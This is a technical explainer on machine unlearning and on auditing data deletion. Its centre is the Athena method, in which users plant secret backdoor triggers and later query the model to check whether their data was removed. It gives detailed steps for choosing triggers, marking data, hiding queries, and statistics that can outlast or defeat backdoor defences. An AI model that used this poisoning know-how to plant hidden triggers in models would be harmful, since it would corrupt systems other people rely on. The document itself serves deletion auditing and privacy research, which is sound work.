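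*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an unlearning method for language models on up to 300 deletion requests in a row. The method skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. It chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning technique depending on how strongly the text affects the model, and updates only the most relevant quarter of the layers. After 300 requests, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 66.0% for a model that had never learned the deleted texts. With simple gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the deleted texts, the score fell to 24.4%, about the level of guessing.

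Xu and colleagues include floods of malicious requests in their threat model, but mainly as a way to ruin the model. Their main experiments used synthetic texts that had not been optimised to be slow or harmful to delete. Skipping repeated passages could save work if an attacker kept sending similar requests, but the provider would have to keep the deleted texts, or numerical summaries of them, for comparison, which is awkward for a system meant to delete data.

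*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the deletion of similar examples. After deleting one example, the method reuses its deletion step for others with highly correlated features, scaled by the correlation and a correction factor. The paper reports an 82-fold speedup over standard influence-function unlearning. The method assumes that similar features produce similar gradients. An attacker could violate this assumption without an elaborate search, for example with two nearly identical images that have opposite labels. Their features have a correlation close to 1, but they pull the weights in opposite directions. Reusing one image's deletion step for the other would still be fast, but it could move the weights in the wrong direction.

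## Running a backdoor test of deletion

Measuring how much computation a deletion takes can't show whether the deleted data still influences the model. A user can check for that influence from outside with a backdoor test. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), the final version of a paper first released in 2020, describes a test that needs only the labels that the provider's model predicts. The provider and the other users don't have to change anything.

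### The procedure

Take again the user who contributes handwritten digits to a company's classifier and wants to be able to check a later deletion.

1. Before uploading anything, she picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps both secret. She also sets aside some images that she will never upload.
2. She adds the trigger to part of her remaining images, changes the labels of those images to the target label, and uploads everything.
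3. Once the company has trained the model, she adds the trigger to some of the images she set aside and counts how often the model gives the target label. If it rarely does, the backdoor hasn't worked and she has no test.
4. She asks the company to delete all her data.
5. When the company says it has done so, she sends new triggered images through an anonymous connection. She counts the hits (answers with the target label) and compares the count with a threshold that she fixed beforehand.

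The main practical obstacle is timing. *TAPE* (2025), a paper on a rival auditing method, objects that users have to plant the trigger before training, when they don't yet know which data they will want deleted. This does rule out most people, since someone who decides to leave a service after five years can't add a trigger to data they have already handed over. The test suits people who plan from the start to check for deletion, whom Sommer and colleagues call "privacy enthusiasts".

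A regulator could plan in the same way. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission recruit people who look like ordinary users, give them software that plants the triggers, and have them test a company such as Clearview AI, a facial recognition vendor. The company's other users would not notice the test.

### Choosing the trigger

A good trigger is unlikely to occur by chance and leaves the rest of the input readable. In images of digits, Sommer and colleagues gave four randomly chosen pixels the colour of the pen stroke. A 28 × 28 image has about 15.6 billion possible sets of four pixels, so a provider is unlikely to guess the right one.

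A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. The researchers set four of these values to the maximum. For photographs of varying sizes, they coloured four spots on a transparent 32 × 32 mask and stretched the mask to fit each picture.

For text, each user chose four positions among the last fifteen words and replaced the words there with four of her own, drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A news item that ends "shares fell after the company cut its forecast for the year" might then end "shares walnut after the company cut oblique forecast for tenor year". A classifier that sorts articles by topic can still use the rest of the text, but a human reader would notice the change.

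People could also spot the marked images. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, point out that the new labels don't match the content, so anyone who looks at a 3 labelled "7" can see that something is wrong. They recommend triggers that work with correct labels. To design one, a user usually has to know the type of model, which Gao and colleagues think the provider should disclose for this purpose. A provider that intends to keep the data has no reason to do so, though an honest one might agree.

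The target label should be random because two users with similar triggers can set off each other's backdoors if they also share a label. The user must be able to submit labels. If the company labels all images itself, she can still add four pixels to an image of a 3, but the company will label it "3" and the model won't learn the backdoor.

### How much data to mark

Participants in the main experiments marked half of their data. On EMNIST, the set of handwritten digits used for the 96% and 11% success rates given earlier, the backdoor success rate rose as participants marked a larger share of their data. The model's accuracy on clean images hardly changed, even when they marked 90%.

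The number of marked images matters as well as the share. When only one user in the EMNIST experiment planted a trigger, 50 marked images gave a success rate of 48.3%, and 100 gave 77.5%. With 30 queries and a false accusation rate of at most 0.001, a user with 50 marked images would fail to detect that her data had been kept about 3% of the time, while a user with 100 marked images would fail about four times in 100 million.

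Sommer and colleagues say that about 30 images would be enough to test a facial recognition company. This looks optimistic, because 30 was the number of test queries in their experiments, not the number of marked training images. Elsewhere they say users need at least a few tens of samples. Someone with only a dozen photographs probably would not get a reliable result, although a regulator could spread a single trigger over several accounts.

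Marking all of the user's images would strengthen the backdoor, but it would make the data useless for teaching the model to read digits and easier for an inspector to spot. The user mostly wants her genuine handwriting removed, and testing the trigger doesn't directly show whether the unmarked images are gone. If the company retrains without her account, it drops the marked and unmarked images together, so a missing backdoor is evidence that it dropped the unmarked ones too. *SMS* (2025) argues that this inference holds only for exact unlearning, since an approximate method could remove the backdoor but leave the influence of the genuine images.

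### Sending the queries

The user must test with images that are new to the provider. Otherwise, the provider could recognise copies of her uploads and answer them with a different model. Sommer and colleagues measured success rates on the 20% of each participant's data that they had kept out of training.

The researchers suggest sending queries through the Tor network, which hides where they come from. If a service requires users to log in, participants can work together so that the account sending a query doesn't reveal whose trigger it contains. Thirty images in a row with the same four odd pixels might still attract attention, so it would be sensible to mix them with ordinary images.

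### Estimating p and q

To set the threshold, the user needs p, the success rate of her trigger when her data is kept, and q, the success rate when it is deleted. She can estimate p in step 3, before she requests deletion. If the backdoor works at all at that point, the model has certainly been trained on her data.

She can estimate q in two ways. If the service is open before she contributes, she can query it then with her trigger, which the model has never seen. Otherwise, she can make up a second trigger, keep it out of her uploads, and query the model with it while she is estimating p. The model should respond to this unused trigger much as it would to the first one after a real deletion.

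In the experiments, q was always close to one divided by the number of classes, for example about 10% with ten digits. A model that classifies the images correctly would produce this figure, because roughly one test image in ten shows the target digit. A user whose target label is "7" could therefore improve the test by leaving out images of 7s, both when she runs it and when she estimates p and q. Any remaining predictions of "7" would then be errors, and q should be much lower.

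Both estimates should be made shortly before the request, because many providers keep training on new data, which can gradually overwrite a backdoor. Sommer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model further on 3,840 new unmarked photographs, a tenth as many as in the original training set. After four passes through them, p had fallen only slightly.

A few years of updates could lower p further. Suppose p was 0.96 when the user joined and has fallen to 0.15 by the time she asks for deletion. If she relied on the old figure, she would take a low number of hits as proof that the company had deleted her data, although she would have got the same result if it had done nothing. If she measured p again the day before the request, she would see that the backdoor no longer works. She could then upload more marked images, wait for the company to train on them, and measure again before asking for deletion.

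q can also drift, for example if other users plant similar triggers. Querying with the unused trigger again after the deletion takes little extra effort. If both triggers now produce the same low rate, the model responds to hers as it does to one it was not trained on.

### The decision rule

The test starts from the presumption that the provider is honest, so the null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data and the alternative is that it kept them. The user reports retention only if the number of hits would be very unlikely if the provider had deleted the data.

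She can make two kinds of error. The false accusation rate, α, is the probability that she reports that the provider kept the data when it actually deleted them. The miss rate is the probability that she reports deletion when the provider kept the data. For a fixed number of queries, lowering one rate raises the other, so she chooses the largest α she can accept and then calculates the miss rate.

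Let n be the number of queries, and suppose that each one is a hit with probability r, independently of the others. The number of hits then follows a binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k hits is

C(n, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n−k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n queries are hits. The probability r equals q if the provider deleted the data and p if it kept them, so the test has to tell two binomial distributions apart. The user looks for the smallest threshold t with

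Σ C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) ≤ α, summed over k from t to n,

and reports retention if she gets t or more hits. The miss rate is the probability of getting fewer than t hits when the provider has kept the data:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to t − 1.

With five queries, q = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the two distributions are as follows.

| Hits | Probability if deleted | Probability if kept |
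|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59049 | 0.00032 |
| 1 | 0.32805 | 0.00640 |
| 2 | 0.07290 | 0.05120 |
| 3 | 0.00810 | 0.20480 |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.40960 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.32768 |

If she reports retention at three or more hits, the false accusation rate is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.0086. The miss rate is the sum of the first three entries for kept data, about 0.058. If she waits for at least four hits, the false accusation rate falls to about 0.0005, but the miss rate rises to 0.263. A user who accepts one false accusation in a hundred should therefore report at three hits. If she accepts only one in a thousand, she should wait for four, and will miss more than a quarter of the providers that kept the data.

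More queries reduce both errors. With the same p and q, and α set at 0.001, the rule gives these results.

| Queries | Hits needed to report retention | False accusation rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.0004 | 0.000015 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0000000045 |

Ten queries are much better than five, and twenty would be enough for almost anyone. Going to thirty adds little if p and q are exact, but it helps if they are rough estimates or the backdoor is weaker than expected.

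### What "confidence" means here

Sommer and colleagues call one minus the miss rate the "deletion confidence", and in one place they describe it as the user's confidence that the provider deleted her data. Statisticians call it the power of the test, the probability of catching a provider that kept the data. The user can calculate it before she sends any test queries. The probability that her provider deleted her data also depends on how common cheating is.

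Suppose that one provider in ten keeps the data, and a user gets three hits or fewer in five queries. The probability that her data is still in the model is then 0.1 × 0.263 divided by (0.1 × 0.263 + 0.9 × 0.9995), or about 3%. If half of all providers cheated, the probability would be about 21%. With 30 queries, the miss rate is so small that a pass would be convincing even if most providers cheated.

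### An error in the printed theorem

A tester who programs the rule from the published formula will get a threshold that is one hit too low. Theorem 1 in *Athena* treats k hits as compatible with deletion if

P(k hits or fewer, given deletion) ≤ 1 − α.

For five queries, q = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.999. The probability of at most two hits is 0.99144, so two hits count as compatible with deletion. The probability of at most three is 0.99954, so the user would report retention at three hits. This rule has a false accusation rate of 0.0086 (see the table above), more than eight times the rate she was willing to accept.

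The inequality compares the wrong probability with the limit. A user who reports at k or more hits makes a false accusation whenever a deleted dataset produces k or more, and the probability of that is one minus the probability of k − 1 or fewer. The condition should therefore be

P(k − 1 hits or fewer, given deletion) < 1 − α.

At three hits, the left-hand side is 0.99144, which is still compatible with deletion. At four, it is 0.99954, so the user reports retention. The proof in the appendix of *Athena* correctly defines the false accusation rate as the probability of exceeding the threshold, but then sets the threshold with the faulty inequality. The theorem in the 2020 version by Sommer and colleagues has the same fault.

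The slip doesn't seem to have affected the reported results, probably because the researchers' own program used the right threshold. For EMNIST, *Athena* gives a miss rate of 3.2 × 10⁻²² with 30 queries. The corrected rule, which counts 10 or more hits as retention, gives the same figure. The printed formula would set the threshold at 9 hits and give about 6 × 10⁻²⁴.

The error can matter to anyone who implements the formula. If, as before, one provider in ten keeps the data and users send five queries, about one accusation in 13 would be false with a threshold of three hits, compared with about one in 180 with a threshold of four.

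### Allowing for rough estimates

The rule requires exact values of p and q, but the user has to estimate them from a limited number of queries. Suppose her own trigger produces 29 hits in 30 queries before the deletion request, and her unused trigger produces 3 in 30. If she takes q to be exactly 0.1, she will report that her data was retained when she sees 10 or more hits in 30 queries.

However, q could be much higher and still produce 3 hits in 30. Its upper 95% confidence limit is about 0.24, and if q were that high, she would accuse an honest provider 16% of the time with a threshold of 10. Sommer and colleagues recommend replacing the estimates with cautious bounds, a higher q and a lower p. The resulting miss rate is then an upper limit if the true values lie within the bounds.

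With q = 0.24, she needs at least 16 hits to keep the false accusation rate below 0.001. The lower 95% limit for p is about 0.85, and with this value she would miss kept data only about 7 times in a million. The miss rate stays this low even with cautious estimates because p and q are so far apart. Sommer and colleagues also describe an alternative in which the user starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of p and q and updates it with Bayes' theorem.

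If p and q are close, no threshold will work well. A user with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 could send hundreds of queries, but it would make more sense to strengthen the backdoor first.

### The main results

The 2020 experiments covered five datasets, and the 2022 version added a sixth, 20News. One user in twenty took part, so marking half of their data put a trigger in about 2.5% of the training examples. The researchers used several types of neural network, including convolutional networks for images and recurrent networks (which read words in order) for text.

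EMNIST and FEMNIST both consist of handwritten digits. The researchers divided EMNIST at random among 1,000 imaginary users, while FEMNIST groups the images by the person who wrote them. ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, contains photographs. AG News contains news articles, with each source acting as a user, and 20News contains messages from online discussion groups.

The table gives the results for 30 queries and α = 0.001. The numbers of hits come from applying the corrected rule to the published values of q, and the other figures are from Sommer and colleagues.

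| Dataset | Classes | p | q | Hits needed to report retention | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 10 | 95.60% | 10.98% | 10 | 3.2 × 10⁻²² |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 99.98% | 8.48% | 9 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.67% | 7.75% | 9 | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| AG News | 4 | 95.64% | 26.49% | 17 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20News | 20 | 75.43% | 4.54% | 7 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

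The threshold depends heavily on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a model that has never seen the trigger almost never gives the target label by chance, so two hits in 30 are enough to report retention. With four classes, chance alone produces about eight hits, so the user needs 17.

The triggers barely changed accuracy on clean inputs. It fell most on ImageNet, by 0.6 percentage points, from 76.1% to 75.5%. On 20News it rose by about a tenth of a point, presumably by chance. Accuracy stayed about the same when every user planted a trigger.

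A miss rate of 10⁻⁷⁷ shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation treats every user as having the average p and q. Some users have a weaker backdoor, and some have a trigger that works by accident because it resembles someone else's. These exceptions are far more common than the probabilities in the table imply. The results do support the conclusion that, for a typical user, 30 queries were more than enough to tell a model trained on her data from one trained without it.

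The test was also far more sensitive than membership inference on unmarked data. Sommer and colleagues checked whether the model was unusually confident about a user's examples, again with 30 queries and α = 0.001. This method missed kept data 99.8% of the time on EMNIST and 94.9% on CIFAR-10. Its lowest miss rate was 71.5%, on 20News. When they allowed a false accusation rate of 10%, the miss rate fell to 15.6% on CIFAR-10 but was still 84.9% on EMNIST. The EMNIST model is about as accurate on new images as on its training images, so its confidence reveals little about which images it was trained on.

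### What the experiments counted as deletion

The "deleted" users in these experiments had never contributed data to the model. For every dataset except ImageNet, the researchers set aside 20% of the users before training and trained on the rest. They then measured q by applying the excluded users' triggers. On ImageNet, they trained on all users' training images and simulated deletion by testing new triggers that nobody had planted.

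They chose this design to save computation. Ideally they would have removed one participant at a time and retrained from scratch, but that would have taken a full training run for each participant. Exact unlearning is supposed to achieve the same result as training without someone's data, so the measured q is a reasonable estimate for a provider that retrains in full.

None of the experiments ran an unlearning algorithm, exact or approximate. The results therefore show that the test can distinguish a provider that did nothing from one that retrained properly, but not what success rate to expect after an approximate update. Such an update starts from a model that has already learned the backdoor, and it might remove the backdoor completely, partly or not at all.

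### How a provider can test itself

A provider can use the same method to look for faults in its own deletion system. In the version Xue and colleagues describe in their survey, the model's owner plants the triggers, runs the unlearning procedure, and checks whether the model's answers to triggered inputs have changed.

The provider may not want its live model to classify certain 3s as 7s, even for a short time. Sommer and colleagues suggest using an "outlier" label as the target, one that the service never uses for real predictions. The digit classifier could have an eleventh label, "planted", in addition to the ten digits. If a triggered image reached the live service, the provider could recognise this label and replace it with the most likely digit.

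A self-test could go as follows.

1. Create test accounts and upload marked images with the outlier label by the same route as customers' data.
2. Train the model. Measure p on a few thousand triggered images that were not in the training data, and measure q with a trigger that nobody planted.
3. Delete the test accounts through the ordinary request form, so that the test includes every step between a customer's request and the updated model.
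4. Measure the success rate again on the model that actually answers customers' queries.
5. If the rate is higher than q, retrain a copy without the test accounts and compare the two models.

Such a test could expose a retraining job that failed without an error message, a second copy of the data that the deletion script missed, or an old version of the model still running on one server. An engineer who checked only the database would see that the records were gone and might miss all of these faults.

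The outlier label also makes the test more sensitive. No genuine image belongs to the extra class, so q should be close to zero. If q is 0.1%, two hits in 30 queries are enough to report retention at α = 0.001, while an ordinary label on EMNIST requires 10. With 2,000 queries, the provider can measure a success rate of 20% with a standard error of less than one percentage point, so it can detect a backdoor that has weakened but not disappeared.

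The test can still miss a small share of undeleted images. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels, Sommer and colleagues removed some of the marked images at random before training. With half of them removed, p was still 80.6%. It fell to 25.2% with 70% removed and to 10.1% with 90% removed, almost the same as the 9.8% for triggers the model had never seen. A deletion script that missed one marked image in ten would therefore have passed. The provider can reduce this risk by planting many more images than the backdoor needs, so that even a tenth of them would raise p measurably.

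Sharded training can hide a backdoor from the test even before deletion. If all of a test account's images are in one of 20 shards, only that shard's model learns the backdoor, and the other 19 models outvote it. An outside user would discover this in step 3 of her procedure and have to abandon the test, but the provider can query each shard's model separately.

Sommer and colleagues also propose using the self-test to measure how well approximate methods work, although a method may treat marked images differently from genuine ones. Anyone judging a test of any method needs to know p before the deletion, the success rate afterwards, q, the number of queries and the threshold. "The backdoor disappeared" means little without p, because a backdoor that never worked would give the same result.

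## When a backdoor test gives the wrong answer

The miss rates in the last table describe an average user. When Sommer and colleagues simulated individual EMNIST users, each with their own success rates, the test failed to detect kept data 2.1% of the time, far more often than the table implies. Most of the extra errors come from particular triggers that behave oddly, so sending more queries often won't help, and the user has to find out what went wrong.

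### The trigger still works after a real deletion

A deleted user's backdoor can still have a high success rate because another user's data keeps it working. Sommer and colleagues found several users with high success rates even though the model had never trained on their triggers. They attribute this to collisions, in which a user still in the training data has a similar trigger and the same target label. Image classifiers are prone to collisions because they respond similarly to a pattern and to a shifted or rotated copy of it. If one user's four pixels form a small square and another's form the same square two pixels to the right, the model may treat the two triggers as the same.

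These cases barely change the average q. Suppose 99 out of 100 deleted users have a success rate of 10% and one has a rate of 95%. The average is then 10.85%, close to the 10.98% that Sommer and colleagues report for EMNIST. But the user with the 95% rate gets 28 or 29 hits in 30 queries, far above her threshold of 10, and accuses an honest provider. Her α of 0.001 doesn't apply, because she calculated it for a q of 10%.

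Collisions become more common as more people plant triggers. Two random four-pixel triggers on a 28 × 28 image share at least two pixels and a target label about once in 86,000 pairs. If that much overlap were enough for a collision, a deleted user's risk of one would be about 1 in 2,100 with 40 other participants and 1 in 107 with 800. On EMNIST, Sommer and colleagues found more collisions when more users took part, even though the average q hardly rose.

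They argue that a user can recognise a conflict because her p and q will be close together. This works if she estimates q with her own trigger before she uploads anything. A collision then shows up immediately, and she can choose another trigger. But if she estimates q with a second, unused trigger, she may measure 95% for p and 10% for q even when the first trigger has a collision. Testing her own trigger before uploading is therefore better wherever the service allows it, although someone who joins later could still cause a collision.

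A regulator that hands out triggers can limit how much they overlap. A 28 × 28 image allows 196 triggers if no two may share a pixel, and 51,156 if any two may share at most one. Triggers must be further apart than this if the classifier tolerates small shifts. The regulator must also keep the list of triggers from the provider and track which accounts share a trigger. If it gives five accounts the same trigger and deletes only one of them, the other four will keep the backdoor working.

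How often triggers interfere depends on their design and on the model. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) tested several published trigger designs in the same image classifier. Images with the Trojan trigger set off the backdoor for the Dynamic trigger 93.66% of the time. Text triggers may be easier to separate. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) planted three trigger phrases in one language model and found only small differences from models with a single trigger. However, a popular test would involve far more than three phrases.

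### Pooling results from several users

Sommer and colleagues propose that users pool their results, mainly so that one person with a collision doesn't wrongly blame the provider. Each user sends 30 queries, and the group averages its values of p and q. But the published figures measure the opposite error, which is how often the test fails to show that the provider kept the data.

| Dataset | One user | Two users | Three users |
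|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 2.1% | 0.01% | below 0.001% |
| FEMNIST | 2.5% | 0.03% | below 0.001% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.8% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| ImageNet | 0.04% | 0.004% | below 0.001% |
| AG News | 8.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| 20News | 7.0% | none observed | none observed |

Pooling helps to catch a provider that kept everyone's data. Whether it prevents false accusations depends on how the group estimates q. Suppose three users test an honest provider, and one of them has a collision with a success rate of 95%. The group sends 90 queries, 30 per user. If it assumes that q is 10% for everyone, it concludes that the provider kept the data when it gets 20 or more hits. The user with the collision gets 28 or 29 hits and the other two get about three each, so the total is about 34. All three users accuse the provider, although two of them would have cleared it if they had tested separately.

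If each user has instead measured q with her own trigger, the average q is 38%, the threshold rises to about 50 hits, and the group correctly reports deletion.

A pooled average can also hide a real failure if the provider treats users differently. Suppose 30 users pool their results, and the provider has deleted everyone's data except one person's. With q = 10%, the group would get about 116 hits in 900 queries on average, which is below the threshold of 120. The group would miss the retained data about two times in three, although the affected user could have detected it alone.

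The calculation also assumes that the users' tests fail independently. If each user has a 2.1% chance of missing kept data, three independent tests all miss it about once in 100,000 cases. But if all three rely on the same faulty software to plant their triggers, their tests may fail together, and the joint miss rate could stay near 2.1%.

Checking each user's result before pooling is safer. A group of three could require at least two members to reach their own thresholds before reporting retention. If one user in a hundred has a collision, this rule produces a false accusation in about 3 cases out of 10,000. With a 2.1% miss rate per user, it misses kept data in about 13 cases out of 10,000. This is higher than the pooled miss rate for EMNIST, but a single odd trigger can't determine the result.

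### Several triggers for one user

A user can get similar protection without finding partners by planting several triggers, each with a different target label. Sommer and colleagues suggest that she use the lowest success rate among them. If the provider deleted her data, at least one trigger should have a low rate, even if another collides with someone else's. If three triggers each have an independent 1% risk of collision, all three would collide in one case in a million.

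However, she has to divide her marked images among the triggers. In the EMNIST experiments, each user had 280 images, of which 224 went into training. Marking half of those gives 112 images, or about 37 for each of three triggers. In the earlier experiment with a single participant, even 50 marked images gave a success rate of only 48.3%.

Relying on the lowest rate also makes it easier to miss kept data, because one weak trigger is enough to clear the provider. If each trigger has a 5% chance of failing, about one user in seven will have at least one that fails. A user should therefore measure every trigger and drop the weak ones before asking for deletion.

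### The trigger stops working although the data is still there

Once the user has measured a high p, anything that later weakens the backdoor can be mistaken for deletion. The most ordinary cause is further training on new data, which can overwrite the trigger. Further training had little effect in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, but Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that more data and more passes could weaken the trigger further.

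Other people's triggers can overwrite hers too. When *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* planted different triggers one after another, the earlier ones generally became less effective. Deleting one user's data might also weaken another user's trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines these side effects in language models by planting eight backdoors, removing one at a time and measuring the other seven. A provider could run the same experiment on its own deletion method.

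A control account helps to separate these causes from deletion. Two people plant different triggers at about the same time, but only one asks for deletion. Suppose both triggers produce 28 hits in 30 queries before the request. If the requester's trigger then gets 3 hits and the control's still gets 28, something specific to the requester's account has changed. If both get about 3, something has weakened triggers in general, and the test can't show whether the deletion worked. Several controls are better than one, since a single trigger might fail for unrelated reasons.

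Backdoor defences, which providers may use for legitimate security reasons, can also weaken the triggers. In the 2020 version of their paper, Sommer and colleagues tested a provider that kept the data and applied Neural Cleanse. This method searches for small input changes that make the model give a particular label and treats them as suspected triggers. It then briefly trains the model on correctly labelled images that carry these patterns. The defence reduced p from 95.60% to 66.61% on EMNIST and from 95.67% to 75.90% on CIFAR-10, but the computed miss rates for 30 queries stayed below 0.0001.

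Neural Cleanse dates from 2019. The 2022 version added two defences published in 2021. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains a copy of the model on a small set of clean images, then makes the original imitate the copy's internal responses. SPECTRE removes statistical outliers from the training data and retrains the model on the rest. These are the results for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | p | q | Miss rate |
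|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.92% | 75.90% | 10.99% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| NAD | 88.72% | 74.94% | 9.60% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SPECTRE | 90.15% | 59.41% | 7.32% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

SPECTRE pushed the miss rate above 0.0001, a level the test had stayed below in 2020. Sending 60 queries would bring the rate below one in a billion for an average user. But an average trigger success rate (p) of 59% may combine users whose triggers still work well with users whose triggers hardly work, and extra queries can't help the second group. The defences were most effective when users marked only a small share of their data, and less effective when more users planted triggers.

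SPECTRE usually removed 40% to 60% of the marked images, which is close to the point where the test fails, so a somewhat better filter could defeat it. In the random-removal experiment described earlier, the miss rate was only 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with half of the marked images gone, but it was 79.8% with 70% gone and 99.9% with 90% gone. SPECTRE also seems to do more damage than random removal, since p was 80.6% after half of the marked images were removed at random. This may be because it tends to find the images that contribute most to the model learning the trigger.

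In a 2025 survey, Xue and colleagues still describe the method as robust against state-of-the-art defences. This claim is stronger than the evidence, because the newest defence in these experiments was from 2021. Sommer and colleagues accept that future defences could weaken the test, but they doubt that a perfect one exists. They cite Feldman's work showing that models sometimes have to memorise examples to learn well from limited data. This makes it hard to remove all memorisation, but it doesn't mean that a model has to memorise a four-pixel backdoor pattern.

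Later work also found that dishonest providers can pass verification while still benefiting from the data. A low backdoor success rate is therefore weaker evidence of deletion when a provider may be trying to deceive the tester than when the only concern is that it forgot to run a deletion job.

### The trigger never works

If p is close to q before the deletion request, a likely cause is that the user marked too few images. She can upload more marked images, or several users can plant the same trigger and later request deletion together. Sharing a trigger strengthens the backdoor, while pooling results from separate triggers only makes the statistical test more reliable.

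The provider's training method may also limit the effect of any one person's data. Differential privacy, for instance, limits each example's influence on a training step and adds noise. Sommer and colleagues tried it on EMNIST with 30 users sharing a backdoor. At a privacy setting of ε = 2, p was 51.7% and the miss rate was 1%, so a group could still run the test. A single user would probably have had much less success. Strong differential privacy also limits what the model learns from her genuine images, so a failed trigger is less worrying than it would be without it.

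Triggers in the same model can interfere with each other even when each works well alone. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) planted several useful triggers in language models, for purposes such as safety and access control. The triggers worked almost perfectly together in some models, but in Gemma-2-9B the access-control trigger was highly reliable alone and much weaker alongside the others. A provider that tries its self-test with one trigger may therefore overestimate p for a test with many.

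Some users can't plant a trigger. A patient normally can't edit a scan before the hospital stores it, and a shop's customer can't add invented purchases to the shop's records. Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024) also object, in *TruVRF*, that letting users plant triggers raises security concerns. Sommer and colleagues argue that only the user who planted a trigger knows it, and that malicious users could plant backdoors anyway. But secrecy isn't complete protection, because triggers can collide, so that one user's trigger activates another user's backdoor.

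Very simple data creates a different problem. If each record has only a few features, changing four of them may destroy information the model needs, so a trigger strong enough to work may reduce accuracy for everyone. Accuracy can also fall with richer data. In the 2020 experiments, it fell from 76% to 72% on ImageNet, although the 2022 version reports a drop of only 0.6 percentage points. Before putting triggers into the live model, a provider running its own test should use a copy to compare clean accuracy with and without the planted data.

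### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High rate after the provider reports deletion | The provider kept the data or still serves an old model | Repeat the test with new images and ask which model version answered |
| | Collision with another user's trigger | Compare with q for the same trigger before upload, and test the user's other triggers |
| | Another account contains the same trigger | Confirm that the provider has deleted every account that used it |
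| | Many test images already show the target label | Remove those images, then measure the rate and q again |
| High rate before the request, low rate afterwards | The provider deleted the data | Check that the control accounts' triggers still work |
| | Later training or a backdoor defence weakened the trigger | See whether the control accounts' rates fell too; if so, treat the test as inconclusive |
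| | The provider removed most of the marked images but not all the data | Ask for a comparison with a model retrained without the account |
| Low rate before the request | Too few marked images | Upload more, or share a trigger with other users, and measure p again |
| | The provider corrected the labels or filtered out the marked images | Ask how it labels and screens uploads |
| | Differential privacy or sharding limits one user's effect on the model | Ask how the provider trains the model; in a self-test, query each shard separately |
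| | Other triggers interfere | Try a new trigger and target label, and measure p with all triggers in place |
| | The user can't alter the data | Choose a test that needs no planted trigger |
| Lower accuracy on clean inputs | The trigger hides useful information, or too many labels are wrong | Mark fewer examples or use a smaller trigger, then measure p and accuracy again |

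## What a passed backdoor test shows about approximate unlearning

If the provider retrains without the user's data, the backdoor success rate is low because the new model was never trained on the trigger. Approximate unlearning only alters the old model's parameters, so a low success rate could mean any of the following.

- The trigger response is gone. The model gives the target label on triggered images no more often than a model that never saw the trigger.
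- The influence of the marked examples is gone, including any effect that has nothing to do with the trigger.
- The influence of the user's ordinary data is gone.

A backdoor test measures only how the model responds to the trigger. Suppose the user of the digit classifier uploaded 100 ordinary images and 100 with her four pixels and the label "7". The company could train its model briefly on other people's images that carry the same four pixels and correct labels. The model would stop answering "7" because of the pixels, and she would conclude that the company had deleted her data. But the company would not have removed the influence of her 100 ordinary images, and whatever else the model had learned from the marked ones could remain.

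### An early comparison with a retrained model

*DEEPOBLIVIATE* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports a backdoor test on the approximate method it introduces. The provider splits the training data into blocks and trains on them in order, saving the model after each. Suppose there are 100 blocks and the deleted images are in block 20. The provider reloads the model saved after block 19 and trains on block 20 without those images, then on the blocks that follow. It stops once the deleted images have almost no new effect on the parameters, perhaps at block 30. It then adds the parameter changes that the original training made between blocks 30 and 100.

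This last step saves most of the time, but it is an approximation. The original model had already been trained on the deleted images when it made those later changes, and a model trained without them would have changed somewhat differently.

The researchers planted 500 marked images in each of three datasets and 1,000 in ImageNet. They compared the original model, a model retrained without the marked images, and the unlearned model. The table averages each model's success rate over three positions of the marked images in the training sequence. The "loose" setting stops retraining earlier than the "strict" one.

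| Dataset | Original | Unlearned, loose | Unlearned, strict | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.7% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 82.9% | 13.3% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| ImageNet | 78.6% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 11.0% |

The results show that the trigger response is almost gone, which is weaker than He and colleagues' conclusion that their method has deleted the backdoor data. In all 24 comparisons behind the table, the backdoor had a higher success rate on the unlearned model than on the retrained one. If the differences were only due to chance, the retrained model should have had the higher rate in some comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with the loose setting, about 4% of the marked images' effect remained.

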